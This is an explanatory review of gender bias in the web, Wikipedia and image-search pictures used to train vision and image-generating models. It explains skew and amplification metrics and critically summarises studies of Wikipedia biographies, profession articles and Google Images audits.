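# Gender bias in the web and encyclopedia images used to train vision and image-generating models

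## What counts as gender bias in a set of images

AI models that describe, sort or generate images learn from pictures on the web, which show women and men at work in unequal numbers. For example, in February 2017 the German Wikipedia's article "Journalist" had many pictures of men and only two of women (Zagovora, Flöck and Wagner, 2017). Whether the article was biased depends on what its pictures should have represented. That could be an equal number of women and men, the German press corps of 2017, or perhaps the journalists its readers were most likely to have heard of.

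### From a web page to a model's output

Dataset builders run programs that collect images from web pages along with accompanying text, which may be a caption, part of an article, or alt text (the description of an image in the page's code). Multimodal models learn from these image-text pairs. WIT, the Wikipedia-based Image Text dataset, takes its pairs from Wikipedia, while LAION, a series of public datasets, takes them from the web at large. After a developer trains a model on the pairs, a user may ask it to draw a journalist or to pick one out of a thousand photographs. A skew on the source pages can shrink or grow at any of these steps. For instance, a filter may discard more pictures of one gender, and many captions don't mention the person's job.

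One of the two kinds of model that matter most here is CLIP, a family of models that score how well a text fits an image. The original version, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), learned from 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. One network turns each image into a list of numbers and another does the same for each text, so both become points in a shared space. Training moves matching images and texts closer together in that space and mismatched ones farther apart. A batch of N pairs has N correct matches and N² − N incorrect ones (*Machine Learning for Brain Disorders*, 2023).

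A diffusion model learns to remove noise from captioned pictures. It then generates a new picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, guided by the user's prompt. Researchers who study training data use Stable Diffusion as their example most often, because its training pairs came from LAION and anyone could inspect them. Stable Diffusion also processes prompts with CLIP's text network, so the two kinds of model are not independent.

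Some newer generators are "rectified flow" models, which take a straighter path from noise to picture and so need fewer steps (Taioli et al., 2026, *DiTailed*). Others are autoregressive, building a picture piece by piece, much as a chatbot builds a sentence (*Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models*, 2026). The broader term "vision-language model" covers any model that processes both images and text, including CLIP and the chat models that answer questions about pictures.

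### Gender skew and the baseline

Gender skew is the share of men minus the share of women among the people pictured. It runs from −1 (all women) through 0 (equal numbers) to 1 (all men). A set with 70 men and 30 women has a skew of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The share of men equals (skew + 1) / 2.

A skew of 0.4 means that 70% of the people in the images are men. Whether that counts as bias depends on the baseline. Compared with an equal split, the set has far too many men. If 70% of the people who do the job are men, the set is accurate. If 85% of them are men, the workforce has a skew of 0.7 and the set underrepresents men.

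Real pictures show the same pattern. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) compared Google Images results with several baselines. Across 685 occupations matched to US labour statistics for 2019, the average skew from equal numbers was 0.15 in the images and 0.08 in the workforce, so a little over half of the skew in the images already existed in the workforce. They also asked 2,500 people which gender they most expected to find in each of 2,986 social categories, which included roles such as "neighbour" as well as jobs. On average, the images were only 0.025 more male than those answers. This last figure deserves some caution because people answered by moving a slider between "female" and "male", which is not quite the same as estimating a headcount, and because any average can hide categories that err in opposite directions.

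*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on image generators, finds both equal numbers ("demographic parity") and real-world statistics ("proportional representation") in use as targets. The argument for statistics is accuracy. Roughly one nurse in ten worldwide is a man, so a set of nurse pictures with equal numbers would overstate the share of men fivefold. But the workforce is itself the product of unequal access to education and discrimination at work, as *FairT2I* (2025) points out, so a set of pictures can match it exactly and still be unfair. Statistics are also hard to apply because a workforce belongs to a particular country and year, while pictures on the web come from all over the world and from many decades. Public opinion has a narrower use as a baseline, since it shows whether pictures go beyond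 what people already expect but not whether those expectations are correct.

The purpose of a study usually determines which baseline to use. Labour statistics suit studies of whether images misrepresent the world, and equal numbers of women and men suit comparisons between datasets because they require no outside data.

Few studies specify how far from the baseline is too far. In their survey, Smith and colleagues found many audits with a "target" but few with a "threshold", a stated margin beyond which a model fails. Some margin is unavoidable because small sets are noisy. If a pool is 70% men, 95% of random samples of 100 people from it will have skews between about 0.22 and 0.58.

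### Three meanings of "bias"

A dataset can show too few women overall, or it can show women and men in stereotyped occupations. In *CLIP the Bias* (2024), Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues call the first problem representation bias and the second association bias. Representation bias is the largest gap between a group's share of the data and its target share. If the target is one half, a set that is 80% men scores 0.3. Association bias is the largest difference, across occupations, between how common an occupation is among the men pictured and how common it is among the women.

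Overall skew and association bias can differ widely, as two invented collections show. The first has 50 plumbers, all men, and 50 nurses, all women. Its overall skew is 0, but its association bias is 1, the maximum. The second has 40 men and 10 women in each occupation. Its overall skew is 0.6, but its association bias is 0, since half of the men and half of the women are plumbers. Researchers therefore can't learn much about stereotypes from a single figure for a whole dataset, and have to compute the skew for each occupation.

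A set of images can show equal numbers of men and women and still be biased in the roles they appear in. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues prompted Imagen, a Google image generator, for a manager talking to a secretary. The samples they print show equal numbers of men and women, but the managers are men and the secretaries are women.

Bias amplification occurs when a model's output is more skewed than its training data, in the same direction. For a given occupation, it can be measured by taking the gender that is the majority in the training pictures and subtracting its share there from its share in the model's output. If men are 70% of the plumbers in the training pictures and 85% of those the model generates, amplification is 15 percentage points. If men are only 60% of the plumbers it generates, amplification is −10 points, meaning the model has reduced the skew.

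The measure comes from *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017), which studied models that recognise activities in photographs. Women were 66% of the people cooking in the training images and 84% in the model's predictions, an amplification of 18 percentage points. On the skew scale the same change runs from −0.32 to −0.68, a difference of 0.36, so comparing figures across papers requires checking which scale each one uses.

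For image generators, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, write the measure as

amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images. Their example is the engineer: 25% women in training and 10% in the output gives 40 − 25 = 15 points. The formula fails when the majority changes sides. A model that turns 60% men into 60% women scores 0, and Seshadri and colleagues leave such occupations out.

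The result also depends on which training pictures are compared with the generated ones. Only 10% of the engineer pictures whose captions did not mention gender showed women, and the model did not amplify the bias in those pictures. This is the closer comparison, because the prompts did not mention gender either.

Some researchers use "amplification" differently. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) compares generated images with the US workforce and calls an occupation "amplified" if the majority gender's share is larger in the images. By this definition, a model that copies a dataset more skewed than the workforce counts as amplifying. Isolating what the model added requires comparing its images with the training data.

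*A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (Nair, Tokas and Kerner, 2025) raises another ambiguity, for models that write captions. If such a model wrongly reports a woman holding a knife, it may have detected the woman and inferred the knife, or detected the knife and inferred the woman, and the two errors need different remedies. This ambiguity doesn't arise when an image generator is given a prompt that names only an occupation, because the inference can only run from occupation to gender.

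### Perceived gender and its limits

All of these measures require a gender label for each person, but people in web pictures have rarely supplied one, so a viewer or a classifier has to judge by appearance. The label therefore records perceived gender, which may differ from the person's own identity.

Using human coders is the older method. Zagovora and colleagues had at least three crowd workers label the gender of each image by its dominant person or, if no one was dominant, by the majority of the people in it. Guilbeault and colleagues cropped out individual faces and took the majority vote of three coders on each. A photograph of one man in front of six women could therefore count as one male image under the first procedure, and as one man and six women under the second. Agreement among coders is good but imperfect. Guilbeault and colleagues report that coders were unanimous on 91% of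 images, but that agreement was only 0.48 on a measure that corrects for chance.

Labeling gender in hundreds of millions of pictures requires software. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, had three vision-language models sort a sample of pictured people into "female", "male", "mixed" and "unclear". They then trained a classifier mostly on cases where all three models agreed, and used it to label about 200 million detected people. It was right on 97.2% of the test cases, but these came from the same pool of agreed examples, which were presumably easier. In a check of 648 images against human annotators, the classifier never confused men with women, though it sometimes assigned a gender from clothing when the person was mostly hidden.

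Appearance is still a weak guide to identity. In *Fairness through Feedback*, Quaresmini and Zanotti (2025) distinguish between sex (largely biological), gender (a matter of self-identification) and gender expression (how a person looks and behaves towards others). A photograph can show gender expression at most. The paper cites a 2019 test by Scheuerman and colleagues of four commercial services, which on average labelled 98.3% of women and 97.6% of men correctly, but 87.3% of trans women and only 70.5% of trans men. None could return a non-binary label.

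Human coders can label people as non-binary, but they often fail to recognise them. In *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025), a study of computer scientists, coders recognised 3 of 15 self-identified non-binary scholars as non-binary. Guilbeault and colleagues also offered the label, which coders chose in 2% of judgements. The team set those judgements aside and collected new ones until every face had three "male" or "female" labels. Non-binary people are therefore either left out of the figures or counted as women or men.

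Perceived gender is still a sensible measure for studying what viewers see and what models learn, since a model, like a viewer, has only the picture and its text. It is less suited to claims about who the people in the pictures are. To test how much this matters, Guilbeault and colleagues repeated their analysis on images of 72,214 celebrities whose self-identified gender was on record, and their findings held.

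Classification errors are a more serious problem when they affect one gender more than the other. If a classifier mistakes 10% of women for men but only 1% of men for women, it will count 545 men and 455 women in a set with 500 of each, a skew of 0.09 in a balanced set. That is larger than the 0.07 gap between Google's images and the US workforce. Guilbeault and colleagues measured that gap using human coders, but found a larger shortage of women when they used a deep-learning classifier instead.

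## How Wikipedia pictures women and men at work

Wikipedia has pictures of working people in two kinds of article. A biography shows one person, who usually has an occupation, while an article about a profession shows whoever its editors picked to illustrate the job. Profession articles tie gender to work more directly because the name of the job appears beside the picture, while the caption in a biography may give only a name and a year. But biographies are far more common. English Wikipedia had about 1.7 million in 2020, whereas Zagovora and colleagues could match only 885 German Wikipedia articles to an official list of professions.

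### Who gets a biography

*Visual Gender Biases in Wikipedia* (Beytía, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) divides the making of a biography into three stages. Editors select who gets an article, build it from text and pictures, and position it by linking it to other articles and creating versions in other languages. To measure the gender gap at each stage, the team started with 6.22 million people listed in February 2020 in Wikidata, a database of structured facts connected to Wikipedia, then looked for articles about them in the ten most spoken languages.

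Their measure is a ratio:

M = q(women) / q(men)

The quantity q can be the number of biographies, the average number of images in each, or anything else that can be measured. A ratio M of 1 means women and men are equal on that quantity, and a ratio below 1 means it is higher for men. When q is a headcount, the ratio converts to gender skew as (1 − M) / (1 + M). The genders come from Wikidata, so these figures don't depend on perceived gender. The team left out 1,223 people with other recorded genders because there were too few to divide by language and occupation.

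Most of the gap comes from the choice of who gets a biography. Women were the subjects of 14.7% of biographies in the Russian edition, 15.6% in the Arabic and 22.5% in the Hindi, the highest share of the ten editions. If all the other biographies are about men, the ratio of women to men (M) ranges from 0.17 in Russian to 0.29 in Hindi, and the skew (men's share minus women's) from 0.71 to 0.55.

*Exploring Wikipedia Gender Diversity Over Time* (Yunus, Chen and Demartini, 2025) gives a more recent count for English, using data up to 2024. It found 126,849 articles about women, or 17.13% of the articles about people, a skew of about 0.66. But its data cover only some 740,000 people, less than half of the English biographies that existed in 2020. *Survival of the Notable* (2024) cites an older figure of 18.51%, so a little under a fifth is a fair summary for English. It also cites a range of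 17% to 23% for seven other large editions. These include Russian and Arabic, for which Beytía and colleagues report lower shares, perhaps because people with no recorded gender were counted differently.

The share of articles about women is rising slowly. According to Yunus and colleagues, women were the subjects of 6.98% of the articles published in 2001 and 23.24% of those published in 2022. The overall share is lower than the 2022 figure because it includes the older articles.

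Selection also produces stereotypes. In Yunus and colleagues' data, men are the majority in every category of person except beauty queens, models and Playboy Playmates. Beytía and colleagues found that the English edition's shortage of women was much worse in the army and religion than in the arts and humanities. Women had 14.5% of the biographies in science and technology. These figures can't be compared with a workforce in any simple way, because there are no statistics on how many women and men merit an encyclopedia article.

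### Pictures, links and translations

Women's biographies on Wikipedia are about as likely as men's to include a picture. Only 39% of English biographies had an image, compared with 73% of Arabic ones, but within each language women's share of illustrated biographies was practically the same as their share of all biographies.

Men's biographies had slightly more images on average in most of the ten languages. The difference was clearest in French and Chinese, while in Indonesian women's biographies had more. In English the difference was statistically significant but tiny. Beytía and colleagues tested it with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the share of women's biographies and the share of men's that have no more than a given number of images. It was 0.015, so the two shares differ by at most 1.5 percentage points for any number of images.

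A small gap in the number of images per biography hardly changes the overall ratio of women's images to men's. That ratio is the ratio of women's biographies to men's, multiplied by the ratio of their average numbers of images. By Yunus and colleagues' count, there are about 0.21 biographies of women for each biography of a man. If women's biographies also had 5% fewer images each (an invented figure), the ratio for images would be 0.21 × 0.95, or about 0.20.

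The gap between women and men varies by occupation. In the English edition, men in the arts had more and better pictures than women in the arts, while in sports women had the advantage on both counts. The team measured picture quality with a neural network trained to distinguish pictures that editors had marked as high quality from random ones, which it did with 85% accuracy. Beytía and colleagues also review an earlier study of Fortune 1000 chief executives, which found no gender difference in the number of images.

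These image counts are weak evidence about who appears in the pictures, because the team counted every image in a biography, whatever it showed. When they read the best-illustrated biographies in science and technology, they found that many of the men were inventors or builders, whose articles could include pictures of devices, plans and sketches. René Laennec, who developed the stethoscope, had 13 images. The woman with the most in their sample was the computer scientist Grace Hopper, with 10, some of which showed the insignia of her ranks in the US Navy. Part of the men's lead therefore comes from pictures of objects such as stethoscopes and bridges, and a collection of only the photographs of people from these pages would show a different gap from the one the team measured.

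Links and translations affect how many times a picture appears. The team found 2.86 million images in the ten editions, but only 1.37 million different ones, so the average image appeared about twice, potentially with a different caption each time. Women are at no general disadvantage in how many languages cover them. In the Russian and Arabic editions, the women with biographies were covered in more languages than the men, and in the Chinese and Indonesian editions, in slightly fewer. Men have a more consistent advantage in links. Earlier studies reviewed by Beytía and colleagues found that the most central biographies in the network of links between articles were mostly about men.

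### Articles about professions

Editors can illustrate an article about a profession with anyone who does the job. Zagovora and colleagues found 906 usable images in 345 of their 885 German articles. Men were the main subject or the majority in 44.8% of the images, and women in 12.4%. Equal numbers of men and women appeared in 5.1%, people whose gender the coders could not recognise in 3.4%, and no people in 34.3%.

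Among the images with a clear majority, men were the majority in 78% and women in 22%, a skew of 0.57. Counting the evenly divided images as half male and half female lowers the skew to 0.52. *Measuring Gender Inequalities of German Professions on Wikipedia* (2016), Zagovora's master's thesis behind the study, gives the workforce figures. Across the professions that had articles, the average was 62.1% men and 37.9% women, a skew of 0.24. The skew in the images was more than twice that in the workforce.

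This comparison is rough because most of the professions behind the workforce average had no pictures. Zagovora's division of the images by who does the job in Germany is more informative. The skews below are calculated from her percentages, excluding images without a majority of either women or men.

| German workforce in the profession | Images of men | Images of women | Skew of the images |
|---|---|---|---|
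| At least 70% men | 48.7% | 6.7% | 0.76 |
| More than 50% men | 47.4% | 8.4% | 0.70 |
| More than 50% women | 38.4% | 20.4% | 0.31 |
| At least 70% women | 33.0% | 32.1% | 0.01 |

In jobs where at least 70% of the workers are women, the workforce has a skew of −0.4 or lower, but the pictures are evenly divided between women and men, so men are clearly overrepresented. In jobs where at least 70% of the workers are men, the workforce has a skew between 0.4 and 1, so the pictures' skew of 0.76 could be about right. The firmest evidence that German Wikipedia misrepresents the workforce therefore comes from the jobs that women mostly do.

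The pictures do follow the workforce to some extent. The percentage of women in a profession correlated moderately (0.34) with the percentage of its article's images that show women. A few articles show only women, such as "Hebamme" (midwife), which is one of only 25 articles out of 885 with a feminine title. Together, those 25 articles have almost ten times as many images of women as of men.

There is similar evidence for English, though from only four occupations. Singh and colleagues (2020) compared pictures of librarians, nurses, computer programmers and civil engineers on four platforms, including Wikipedia, with US labour statistics, as Electronics360 describes in *Image searches reinforce gender bias and stereotypes* (2020). On Wikipedia, men were overrepresented in both the typically female and the typically male jobs, according to Beytía and colleagues. Across the platforms in general,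 however, women were overrepresented as librarians and nurses, according to infoDOCKET's *Occupational Gender Bias Prevalent in Online Images, Rutgers Study Finds* (2020).

That difference could affect what a model learns. Wikipedia's pictures seem to show too many men as both nurses and engineers, whereas pictures that exaggerated stereotypes would show too many women as nurses and too many men as engineers. Wikipedia's pictures therefore seem to link nursing with women less strongly than the labour statistics do, even though they underrepresent women overall.

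### Faces in English Wikipedia

Guilbeault and colleagues looked at far more categories when they repeated their Google Images analysis with pictures from English Wikipedia. They took the pictures from the 2021 WIT dataset, so of these studies, theirs uses the images closest to what models learn from. They found Wikipedia images for 1,523 of the 3,495 kinds of person they had taken from WordNet, a database of English words. In one analysis, men were the majority in 80% of 495 categories. In another, which covered 1,244 categories, 68% of all faces were male, a skew of 0.36.

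The drop from 1,523 to 1,244 categories is probably due to pictures without a usable face, since coders found no face in 18% of the images they were given. The same pictures appear in Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan's *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (2025), where 1,251 categories had faces that coders could classify by both gender and age. The 495 are a subset of the 1,244, and the team doesn't explain in the main text of the 2024 paper how it chose them. Most likely, the other categories had too few faces. The 2025 paper has 14,709 Wikipedia images, fewer than 12 per category on average, and a category with a single face can only score −1 or 1. Leaving out the smallest categories would make sense, but without knowing the rule it is hard to say how much the 80% depends on it.

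Both figures use equal numbers of women and men as the baseline. The comparisons with the US workforce and public opinion were for Google's images, so the Wikipedia results show that men outnumber women but not whether the gap is larger than in real life. The categories also include roles that are not jobs.

The team also concluded that Wikipedia's images are much more skewed than its text. They measured the text with word embeddings, which place each word in a numerical space according to the words that occur near it. A category such as "physician" counts as leaning male if it lies closer to words like "he" and "man" than to "she" and "woman". Only 54% to 59% of categories leaned male, depending on the version of the embeddings, and the average lean was below 0.06.

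Guilbeault and colleagues describe the text used for their word embeddings as 5.6 billion words from Wikipedia in 2014. Bri and Bayer, in *Images on Wikipedia "amplify gender bias"*, a review for Wikipedia's community newspaper *The Signpost*, noticed that the software's documentation lists a different source, Wikipedia combined with Gigaword, an archive of newswire reports going back to 1994. Gigaword contains 4.3 billion words, roughly three-quarters of the total.

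The objection seems right, and it removes most of the support for the claim that Wikipedia's text is nearly neutral while its pictures are not. It doesn't affect the 80% or the 68%, which come from people labelling faces, or the comparison between Google's images and Google News. Some evidence also suggests that the text is not neutral. In the German profession articles, men were on average 83% of the people named, slightly more than their 78% of the images with a clear majority. Counting names is a different measure from word embeddings, so this does not settle the question for English, but it doesn't suggest that the pictures are more skewed than the text.

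In the 2025 paper, coders assigned each face in Wikipedia's pictures to one of seven age brackets, and the women averaged 0.71 of a bracket younger than the men. The gap probably doesn't come only from how coders see women, because among celebrities whose ages were on record, the women pictured on Wikipedia were on average 3.27 years younger than the men. Guilbeault and colleagues found no systematic age difference between women and men in the US workforce. Adding pictures of women until the numbers were equal would not by itself correct the age gap.

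### Why men predominate

Beytía and colleagues favour the explanation that most editors are men. Studies they review put women at between 8.5% and 16.1% of editors, and *Survival of the Notable* cites a 2019 estimate of 15% to 20% from Katherine Maher, then head of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site. Editors also tend to write proportionally more about people of their own gender. This fits the selection gap well, but it doesn't explain why women's biographies in Chinese have more text than men's but fewer images, when the same community produces both. The interests of a small group of editors can matter as much as the overall gender balance. Russian has the lowest share of women's biographies among the ten languages, but they are of relatively high quality, and a group called "Project: Feminism" looks after most of the best ones.

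Wikipedia's notability rules may also disadvantage women. They require substantial coverage in independent published sources, so if journalists and historians write less about women, even an impartial editor will accept fewer articles about them. There is some evidence of unequal treatment beyond the effect of these rules. *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026), an overview of research on Wikipedia, reports that women are less likely to have articles than white men of similar notability. Wagner and colleagues (2016) described a "glass ceiling" in which only very notable women get biographies, so the women included are slightly more notable on average than the men.

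Beytía and colleagues found more mixed results. They used the number of languages with an article about a person as a rough measure of notability, and men scored higher in Chinese, Indonesian and Spanish. The measure is imperfect because it also depends on editors. Beytía and colleagues also cite studies finding that editors neither propose nor carry out more deletions of articles about women. If women are held to a higher standard, it probably happens earlier, when someone decides whether to start an article.

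The historical record must account for a good part of the gap. Women are the subjects of only 5% to 10% of the biographies of people born in the 17th and 18th centuries, according to research cited in *Survival of the Notable*. Articles about professions are often histories too, so one about smiths can draw on centuries of pictures, nearly all of men. In Zagovora's count of names, which partly tests this explanation, women outnumbered men in 3.1% of the articles that named anyone, but in 22% when she counted only people born after 1960. Some of that rise may be chance, because a single name can change the majority in an article with only two or three recent names. Even so, women remained the minority in most articles, and Zagovora and colleagues found the same imbalance in some modern professions, so history does not explain why the gap persists for living people.

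Several Wikipedia editors who commented on the *Signpost* review blamed the supply of pictures. Wikipedia relies mainly on images that anyone may reuse. One commenter pointed out that many photographs enter the public domain only after 95 years or more, and old photographs of people at work are mostly of men. This is plausible for profession articles but doesn't fit the biographies so well. If free pictures of women were much scarcer, women's share should fall when one counts only the illustrated biographies, and it barely does. (Women's biographies tend to be of more recent people, who are easier to photograph, and this could hide some of the scarcity.)

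For profession articles, editors' ideas of what an illustration is for may matter more. One commenter argued that since most nurses are women, a neutral picture of a typical nurse would show a woman. If every editor reasoned this way, a profession with 60% men could end up with pictures of men only, because the German articles with any pictures have fewer than three on average. Professions with mostly women would also have mostly women in their pictures, but in the German articles they did not. Either the editors did not reason this way, or the available pictures were already skewed towards men.

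It would help to compare the pictures that editors use with the free ones they pass over. Beytía and colleagues suggest that editors of biographies might lack access to a picture, lack permission to publish it, or decide against it, but they cannot distinguish these reasons with their data. In at least one case, a suitable picture was available. After reading the review, an editor looked for a good photograph of a woman to add to the article "Mechanic" and found one.

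## How image search and other websites picture occupations

Wikipedia's editors mostly use pictures that anyone may reuse. Other websites have more pictures to choose from and choose them for different reasons. A clinic wants to look trustworthy, a newspaper shows whoever is in the news, and a stock photo agency offers what its customers will buy. Researchers have mostly studied these sites through Google Images, because a single search collects pictures from many of them. But Google's ranking system selects the results, and it may favour one gender.

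Google's image results seem to show a smaller share of men than Wikipedia's pictures. Men are about 57% of the people pictured in an average category on Google, compared with 68% of all faces in English Wikipedia, although the two figures cover different sets of categories.

### Early audits of Google Images

Research on bias in image search began with Kay, Matuszek and Munson's *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015). In July 2013 they downloaded the first 100 Google results for each of 96 occupations and had three crowd workers label the gender of the people in each picture. They kept only 45 of the occupations because many searches returned too few clear pictures of workers. "Firefighter" returned dark silhouettes in uniform, "baker" returned people with the surname Baker, and many of the pictures for "hairdresser" also showed a client.

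Women were slightly underrepresented in the image search results compared with US labour statistics. For a job with equal numbers of women and men, Kay and colleagues' model predicts about 45% women in the pictures (their coefficient gives 43.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 38.9% to 48.2%). They also found weaker evidence (p = 0.06) that the pictures exaggerate stereotypes, with the majority gender in a job making up an even larger share of the people pictured.

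The two effects add up in male-dominated jobs, so the pictures clearly overrepresent men, but roughly cancel out in female-dominated jobs, where the gender mix in the pictures is close to that of the workforce. German Wikipedia had the opposite pattern, with its clearest errors in female-dominated jobs.

The pictures also portrayed women and men differently. Many of the female construction workers were sexualised caricatures who almost certainly did not work in construction. More generally, crowd workers rated people of the minority gender in a job as slightly less professional and slightly more inappropriate. Kay and colleagues could not tell whether the pictures were worse or the raters were biased against people who didn't fit the stereotype. If the pictures were worse, a headcount would overstate how well the results represent women in jobs where they are the minority.

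Metaxa, Gan and colleagues (2021), in *An Image of Society*, compared image search results with the US workforce of 2020. They found that women made up 42% of the people pictured for a field in which 50% of workers were women. This is well within the margin of error of the 2013 estimate, so there is no sign that the results had become more balanced.

Pew Research Center's *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches* (2018) covered 105 occupations and over 10,000 images, using software to estimate the gender of the people pictured. Valley News reported that men's share of the images was higher than their share of the workers in 57% of the occupations. Most of the people pictured as bartenders, probation officers and medical scientists were men, although women outnumber men in those jobs.

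Pew's results on stereotypes, however, point in the opposite direction from Kay's. According to HR Dive, one gender made up at least 80% of the workers in 38% of the jobs, but at least 80% of the people pictured in only 21% of the image searches. Classifier errors may explain some of this difference. If a classifier is right 90% of the time for both genders, it will count only 78% men in a set of pictures with 85% men, which moves the job below the 80% threshold. Pictures that include customers or patients could have a similar effect, and Kay and colleagues dropped occupations with many such pictures. All three audits found too few women overall, but they don't settle whether search results exaggerate the stereotype of each job.

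Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, asked whether image search results differ between societies with more and less gender equality. They searched Google Images for "person" in each country's main language, using connections that appeared to come from that country. They avoided job titles because many languages have different forms for women and men, such as "la doctora" and "el doctor" in Spanish. In November 2021, men made up about 90% of the results in Hungary and Turkey, 50% in Iceland and Finland, and 30% in Belgium.

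The share of men was higher in countries with more gender inequality, as measured by the World Economic Forum. The correlation was 0.47 across 37 countries in August 2021 and 0.50 across 52 countries in November, so inequality accounts for about a quarter of the variation between countries. Some of the rest is probably noise, since results from the two rounds of searches correlated at only 0.60 for the 30 countries in both. The cause is also unclear from these correlations. For example, local websites might show more men, or local users might click on men more often.

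### Google Images in 2020

Most audits use search terms that the researchers picked by hand, as *Perceptions in Pixels*, a study of image search, points out. In an earlier study, Guilbeault and colleagues reduced this problem by searching for all 3,495 kinds of person in WordNet. In August 2020 they collected the first 100 images for each, 349,500 in total. They ran the searches from servers in New York City with new Google accounts, so that search history could not affect the results. Three people then labelled the gender of each face.

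The main averages cover the 2,986 categories for which the team could also measure gender in news text. The mean skew of the images was 0.14, which corresponds to 57% men. Men were the majority in 62% of the categories.

Across the 685 occupations with US labour statistics, the average skew was 0.15 in the images and 0.08 in the workforce. This means that, on average, men were 57.5% of the people pictured and 54% of the workers, a gap of 3.5 percentage points.

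This gap is smaller than the 6 or 7 points that Kay and colleagues estimated for a balanced job, or the 8 points that Metaxa and colleagues found. Part of the reason may be that Guilbeault and colleagues averaged over all kinds of jobs, which should give a smaller gap than looking at a balanced job. In a job with 97% men, men's share of the pictures can exceed their share of the workforce by at most 3 points, and Kay and colleagues found hardly any gap in jobs with mostly women.

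The average is also a poor guide to any particular job. Women were 11% of the people pictured in the 2013 searches for "CEO" but 27% of US chief executives, according to *Who's a CEO?* (2015), a news release from the University of Washington.

Guilbeault and colleagues repeated the searches from Amsterdam, Bangalore, Frankfurt, Singapore and Toronto, with similar results. The findings also held when they collected more images for each category, and when they controlled for how often people search for the category, whether the same image appeared in several searches, and whether the people were photographed or animated. Women were still underrepresented when the team searched for "female" and "male" versions of each category, such as "female doctor". The gap is therefore unlikely to result from the choice of city or counting method, though it may have changed since August 2020.

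### Are images more biased than text?

Guilbeault and colleagues also concluded that gender bias is stronger in images than in text. They compared the Google images with a word-embedding model trained on more than 100 billion words from Google News. The mean score was 0.03 for the text and 0.14 for the images. For the 685 occupations, the text had a mean of about 0, which would make it less male than the workforce.

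The image score comes from counting faces, while the text score reflects how close a category is to male and female words. The text score can't be converted into a percentage of men, and a score of 0 doesn't mean the text mentions women and men equally often.

The raw text scores were also much smaller than the image scores. They ran from −0.42 for "chairwoman" to 0.33 for "guy", whereas some categories had only female or only male faces and so reached −1 or 1. To make the ranges match, the team stretched the text scores, treating the two sides of zero separately. Since both sides begin almost exactly at zero, this amounts to

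stretched score = raw score / 0.33 for male-leaning categories

stretched score = raw score / 0.42 for female-leaning categories

A raw score of 0.10 becomes 0.30, and one of −0.10 becomes −0.24. The most extreme category on each side therefore sets the scale for the others on that side. If "chairwoman" had not been on the list and the next most female category had scored −0.30 (an invented figure), every female score would have been 40% larger, and the same text would have looked more biased.

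This matters most for the claim that images are more extreme for both male and female categories. Any number of categories can have an image score of 1, because that only requires all of their faces to be male. In the stretched text scores, only the most male category gets a 1. The size of the difference between images and text therefore depends partly on the method, and 0.14 and 0.03 do not mean that images are over four times as biased.

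The stretching biases the comparison against the separate claim that women are more underrepresented in images than in text. It multiplies male scores by about 3.0 and female scores by about 2.4, which makes the text look more male and therefore closer to the images. Stretching doesn't affect the share of categories that lean male, because it never moves a score across zero. That share differs modestly, at 62% for images and 56% for text, but it still depends on where zero lies, and so on which words represent women and men.

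In reply, Guilbeault and colleagues report that their results held with other ways of normalising the scores, other gender words and other language models, including GloVe, BERT and GPT-3. They also trained a new model on news from 2021 to 2023, because the original Google News text dated from 2013, seven years before the images. These checks make it unlikely that the result comes from one unusual model or from old articles, but all of these models measure closeness between words rather than counting people.

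Another comparison does not use word embeddings. In an experiment on what viewers come to believe, participants searched for 54 occupations and uploaded either an image or a written description of each. Annotators labelled every upload as female, male or neutral. A text counted as neutral if it had no gendered names or pronouns, and an image if it had no recognisable face. On a scale from 0 to 1, the images were on average 0.42 more strongly gendered than the texts.

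This is better evidence, but much of the difference may come from texts that don't mention gender. Suppose ten people upload pictures of an engineer, all of men, and ten others upload descriptions, of which three say "he" and seven are neutral. The images would score 1 and the texts 0.3, even though neither set includes a woman. The paper itself argues that writers can leave gender out more easily than photographers can.

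The uploads therefore support the claim that images convey gender more often than text does. They don't establish that images show a more unequal mix of women and men than text does when it mentions gender. The first point matters more for a model that learns from image-text pairs, because when a caption reads only "engineer", the model can get the gender only from the picture.

The comparison with the workforce is more reliable than the comparison with text, because the image data and the labour statistics are both headcounts. The 3.5-point gap between images and the workforce does not depend on any conclusion about text.

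### The ages of women and men

Guilbeault and colleagues (2025) compared the apparent ages of women and men in nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb (a film and television database), Flickr and YouTube. In every source, women appeared younger than men on average. The table gives the main figures from sources other than Wikipedia.

| Pictures | Source of the ages | How much younger women were |
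|---|---|---|
| Google Images, 3,434 categories | Human coders | 0.37 of an age bracket |
| Google Images, celebrities | Dates of birth | 5.35 years |
| IMDb, celebrities | Dates of birth | 6.5 years |
| Faces from across the web (UTK dataset) | Software | 5.12 years |
| Flickr (Adience dataset) | Software | 0.18 of an age bracket |

The age brackets can't be converted into years because they have different widths. On Google, coders chose between brackets such as 25–34 and 35–54. The YouTube data came from two existing collections of celebrity faces. In one, 33% of the women and 20% of the men were labeled "young".

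Makeup and photo filters could make women look younger than they are, but they can't explain the gaps based on dates of birth. Co-author Delecourt also says in an article by Dylan Walsh of UC Berkeley that the team found the same pattern in text, which makeup and filters can't affect. The celebrity figures, however, show the true ages of people the entertainment industry chose to make famous, so IMDb could be portraying that industry accurately. The Google searches are more informative about ordinary occupations.

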